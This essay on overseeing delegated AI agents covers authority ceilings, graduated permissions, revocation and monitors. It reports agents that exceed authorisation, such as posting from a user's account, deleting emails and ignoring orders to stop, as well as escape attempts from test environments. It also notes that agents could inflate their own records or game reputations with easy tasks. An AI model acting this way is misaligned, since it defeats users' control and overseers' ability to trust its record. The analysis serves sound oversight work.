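When agents are easy to replace, a firm may choose one whose record overstates its accuracy. Suppose the firm tries ten agents, each of which is right 90% of the time, on 100 invoices each, and keeps the one with the best record. That agent will typically have made 94 or 95 right decisions, but it will go on to get 90% right like the others. If the firm keeps choosing agents by a measure they can inflate, selection can favour those that inflate it. The firm may then end up with inflated results even though none of the agents plans ahead, unlike the startup in the theory of performance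 boosting, which inflated its figures on purpose.

### How often agents exceed their authority

A firm choosing an AI agent needs to know roughly how often agents deviate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised, and expanded them into 286 test tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply there from the user's account. An agent can complete each task without overstepping, but nothing blocks the unauthorised action.

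Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The runs covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across these 24 combinations. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs, although the tasks on which agents consult the user may differ from those on which they don't.

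Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around pressures known to make agents misbehave, so one in five is not the rate in everyday use. The difference in rates between combinations is more useful to a principal. If a firm could recognise every unauthorised action, it would need to watch an agent with the worst rate do about 45 tasks like these, on average, before the agent's record was 100 times as likely under the worst rate as under the best (a likelihood ratio of 100).

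The firm would have to look for unauthorised actions directly. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports from the same study that an agent's completion rate did not correlate with how often it overstepped. Checking only for damage would also miss many cases, because agents overstepped in 20.8% of runs when the action did no direct harm and in 17.9% when it did.

### Agents that change while they hold authority

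An AI agent may keep its name and account while its supplier replaces the model, or while it acquires new tools and stores new instructions in its memory. Its record may therefore describe a system that has since changed, whereas a clerk's record describes the same person from year to year.

Suppose that after 1,000 good rounds the invoice firm is practically certain its agent is careful. The supplier then updates the model, and one update in ten makes an agent careless. The firm should now put the chance of carelessness at 10%, however long the old record was. If the agent is still careful, it takes an average of about 65 more rounds to bring the firm's estimate down to 1%. Drift detection can catch unannounced changes, but a firm that knows about an update need not wait for it.

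Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose listing in advance the changes that should leave a grant of authority in force, and call this list the transition envelope. If a change falls outside it, a monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is harmless. They describe six overlapping kinds of change, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

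| What changes | Invoice example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the agent | The supplier replaces the model | Test the agent again |
| Capability | The agent gains access to bank transfers | Work out again what it may do |
| Delegation | The agent passes supplier checks to a sub-agent | Give the sub-agent only what that task needs |
| Task phase | The agent moves from checking invoices to paying them | Require a separate permission to pay |
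| Trust | The agent stores text from a supplier's email as a standing rule | Trace where the rule came from and review large payments |
| Enforcement | Somebody turns off the second-signature check | Stop until a person outside the agent's control approves |

A change of task phase is the easiest change to overlook because the agent itself stays the same. An agent's good record of checking invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle payments.

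Other rules for when a grant lapses are simpler but cruder. Cancelling the grant after any change would stop the agent even when the change was harmless. Cancelling it only when the list of tools changes would miss a new model or a new task phase. Asking the user to confirm every action would catch everything but would constantly interrupt them.

### A ceiling that no record can raise

Zhang and Zhang also propose a ceiling, fixed when the user grants authority. For example, the invoice firm might let a new agent approve payments of up to 1,000 and raise this limit to 5,000 once it has a good record, with a ceiling of 10,000. The firm can reduce the active limit at any time and raise it when the agent meets stated conditions, but it can raise the ceiling only by making a new grant.

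Zhang and Zhang allow the agent's record to influence its authority only below the ceiling, because the agent helps produce that record. It might write the tests its own code has to pass, or choose which results to report. Even accurate results show only that the agent is competent, not that it would resist a malicious instruction hidden in a document. If the agent can produce all the evidence needed to reach the highest active limit, the firm should assume that it may do so, and only the ceiling is guaranteed to hold. Guaranteeing a lower limit requires something the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit or a manager's signature.

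They prove that no change in the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling. Let B be the set of effects the ceiling allows and P the set currently active. The proof is a chain:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B

Each set lies inside the next, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
- An action never does more than the monitor understood it to request.
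- The authority of the agent and of any sub-agents stays within a ceiling that the user set.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

The proof is short because most of what it needs is assumed. A payment tool that secretly sent a copy of each invoice to another company would violate the second assumption. The theorem also doesn't establish whether an allowed payment is a good idea. An agent with a ceiling of 10,000 per payment could approve 30 fraudulent invoices for 9,000 each, so the firm also needs a limit on the number or total of payments. Zhang and Zhang's detailed version includes a limit on the number of actions.

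The ceiling also limits the loss from a patient opportunist, whose good record gives no warning. The firm still has to choose the ceiling, and Zhang and Zhang do not measure how often agents would outgrow it or how often harmless changes would suspend a grant.

### Many copies with one record

A firm can run 100 copies of an agent at once, each deciding one invoice per round. If they are all careless for the same reason, pooling their results brings the likelihood ratio to 100 in just over one round instead of 104. This saves time but doesn't avoid any wrong decisions, because the firm still needs results from about 104 invoices.

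Pooling assumes that the errors are independent, but errors made by copies of one model often are not. Each error doubles the ratio, so if 20 copies misread the same supplier's new invoice format, counting 20 separate errors multiplies it by about a million. But the errors may have a single cause, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence and the correct multiplier closer to two.

A shared record can also hide one bad copy. If one copy has stored a harmful rule in its memory and has an error rate of 20%, while the other 99 have a rate of 10%, the overall rate is 10.1%. The firm therefore needs a record for each copy as well as one for the model they share. Erasing a copy's memory may be enough if only that copy's record is bad. If the shared record is bad, replacing one copy with another won't help, and the firm may have to stop all of them and handle its invoices another way.

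Collective withdrawal is also a poor threat. Suppose the firm withdraws authority from all 100 copies whenever one of them gets an invoice wrong. Even if they are all careful, one will almost certainly make a mistake in the first round, so no copy can keep its authority by taking care. The exception is when the copies all reason alike, so that carelessness in one means carelessness in all. The firm is then dealing with one agent that handles 100 invoices per round. Zhang and Zhang do not solve the problem of governing a population of agents.

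### Graduated authority

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose adjusting an agent's authority according to how much the principal trusts it. A less trusted agent would face a cap on transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a high reputation would work with little intervention. In high-stakes fields, an agent would get access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a person had approved it. An agent that passes work to another could hand over only the permissions that the subtask requires.

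The system would automatically cancel an agent's active credentials, and any it had passed down the delegation chain, if the agent's reputation fell suddenly or a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour.

Su gives a more specific version with five levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read files, mail and calendars | None |
| 1 | Write drafts that have no outside effect | One review period with verified results |
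| 2 | Send messages and invitations | Reputation of at least 0.7 and no incidents |
| 3 | Run code, change files and use paid services | Reputation of at least 0.8 and money in reserve |
| 4 | Spend money, sign, delete and contact third parties | A person approves each action |

An agent moves to a lower level after a verified incident or a sustained fall in its reputation. Level 4 always requires a person's approval, so an agent can't earn the right to take the most serious actions alone, however good its record. Zhang and Zhang describe this as a ceiling on its independent authority at level 3. Tomašev and colleagues don't set a limit that applies in every case.

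A reputation score that averages past reviews reacts slowly. Suppose each new review counts for 20% of the score. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that starts scoring 0.5 falls below 0.8 after two reviews and below 0.7 after four. If the firm reviews the agent every 100 tasks, as in Su's simulation, the agent could keep sending messages for 400 tasks after its work deteriorated. The incident rule has to cover any problem that can't wait that long.

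Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents could also raise their reputations by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for different skills. They did not test this proposal experimentally, so it is unknown how well it would work with agents that adapt to it.

### Making a withdrawal take effect

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an AI agent to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. According to SmarterArticles, the agent started deleting emails, ignored her instructions to stop, and kept going until she ran to the computer it was working on.

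Stopping the program may not be enough either. Suppose the invoice firm shuts its agent down at noon, but the agent has already scheduled a payment for five o'clock, given a sub-agent its own login and left a request in another company's queue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of success can mislead. A program can end while work it started elsewhere continues. A service may confirm a cancellation when it has only received the request. Cancelling a login may not affect other logins derived from it or work that a service has already accepted.

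Cancelling everything connected with the agent can go too far. The sub-agent may also work for the sales department under a separate permission, and the firm has no reason to interrupt that work. Zhu and Wang therefore withdraw one grant of authority at a time:

1. A central register closes the grant, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each service that could carry out an action, such as the bank, sets up a barrier against further actions under the old grant.
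3. The services account for every task, login and scheduled action that depends on the grant. They close each one or move it to another valid grant that is sufficient by itself.
4. The system matches the requests that each service has sent with those that others have received, in case one is still on its way.
5. A separate checker reports that the old grant can no longer cause any action, that it still can, or that the evidence is insufficient.

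Waiting longer never changes the third answer to the first. If a service can't report what it has accepted or block later actions, the firm can't confirm that the withdrawal is complete. The procedure also doesn't undo anything, so a payment that the bank accepted before it began blocking new actions may still go through.

Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 scenarios, including a delayed action, a restart and a lost message, and all gave the expected result. When the system only cancelled the task or only closed the grant, an action scheduled earlier still went through. Adding the barrier stopped it. The tests involved no outside services, and the guarantee covers only services that the firm has registered. Cancelling credentials down the chain, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, would therefore be only part of a withdrawal.

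### Withdrawals in 2026

Several AI companies and testers found in 2026 that agents had gone beyond their tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across ten of those runs. They broke no technical barrier, because the test gave them more access than their task required.

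Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also built a classifier, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. One clear instance is therefore enough to withdraw the agent's authority for that task, as it was for a policy that ruled an action out.

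It is harder to judge how far such evidence applies to other work. Anthropic concluded in September that the conduct was misaligned but narrow. The models had kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, had not hidden what they did, and were unlikely to behave this way unless told to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. In evaluations run inside its own containment software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems it was not supposed to access. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

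According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic also took broader measures, including releasing models first to selected partners, slowing some releases and pausing some training, but neither was stopping altogether. Such pauses are costly for the companies, which limits how long they are likely to last.

The harm an agent does before it loses its authority depends on how soon somebody notices the misconduct and how fast the company can then halt the agent. Suppose an agent acts once per second and a halt takes effect 30 seconds after the company orders it. The agent could take 30 more actions after the order, and 100 copies could take 3,000. But if nobody notices the misconduct for a month, each copy could take about 2.6 million actions before anyone orders the halt. This company would gain far more from noticing misconduct sooner than from halting its agents faster.
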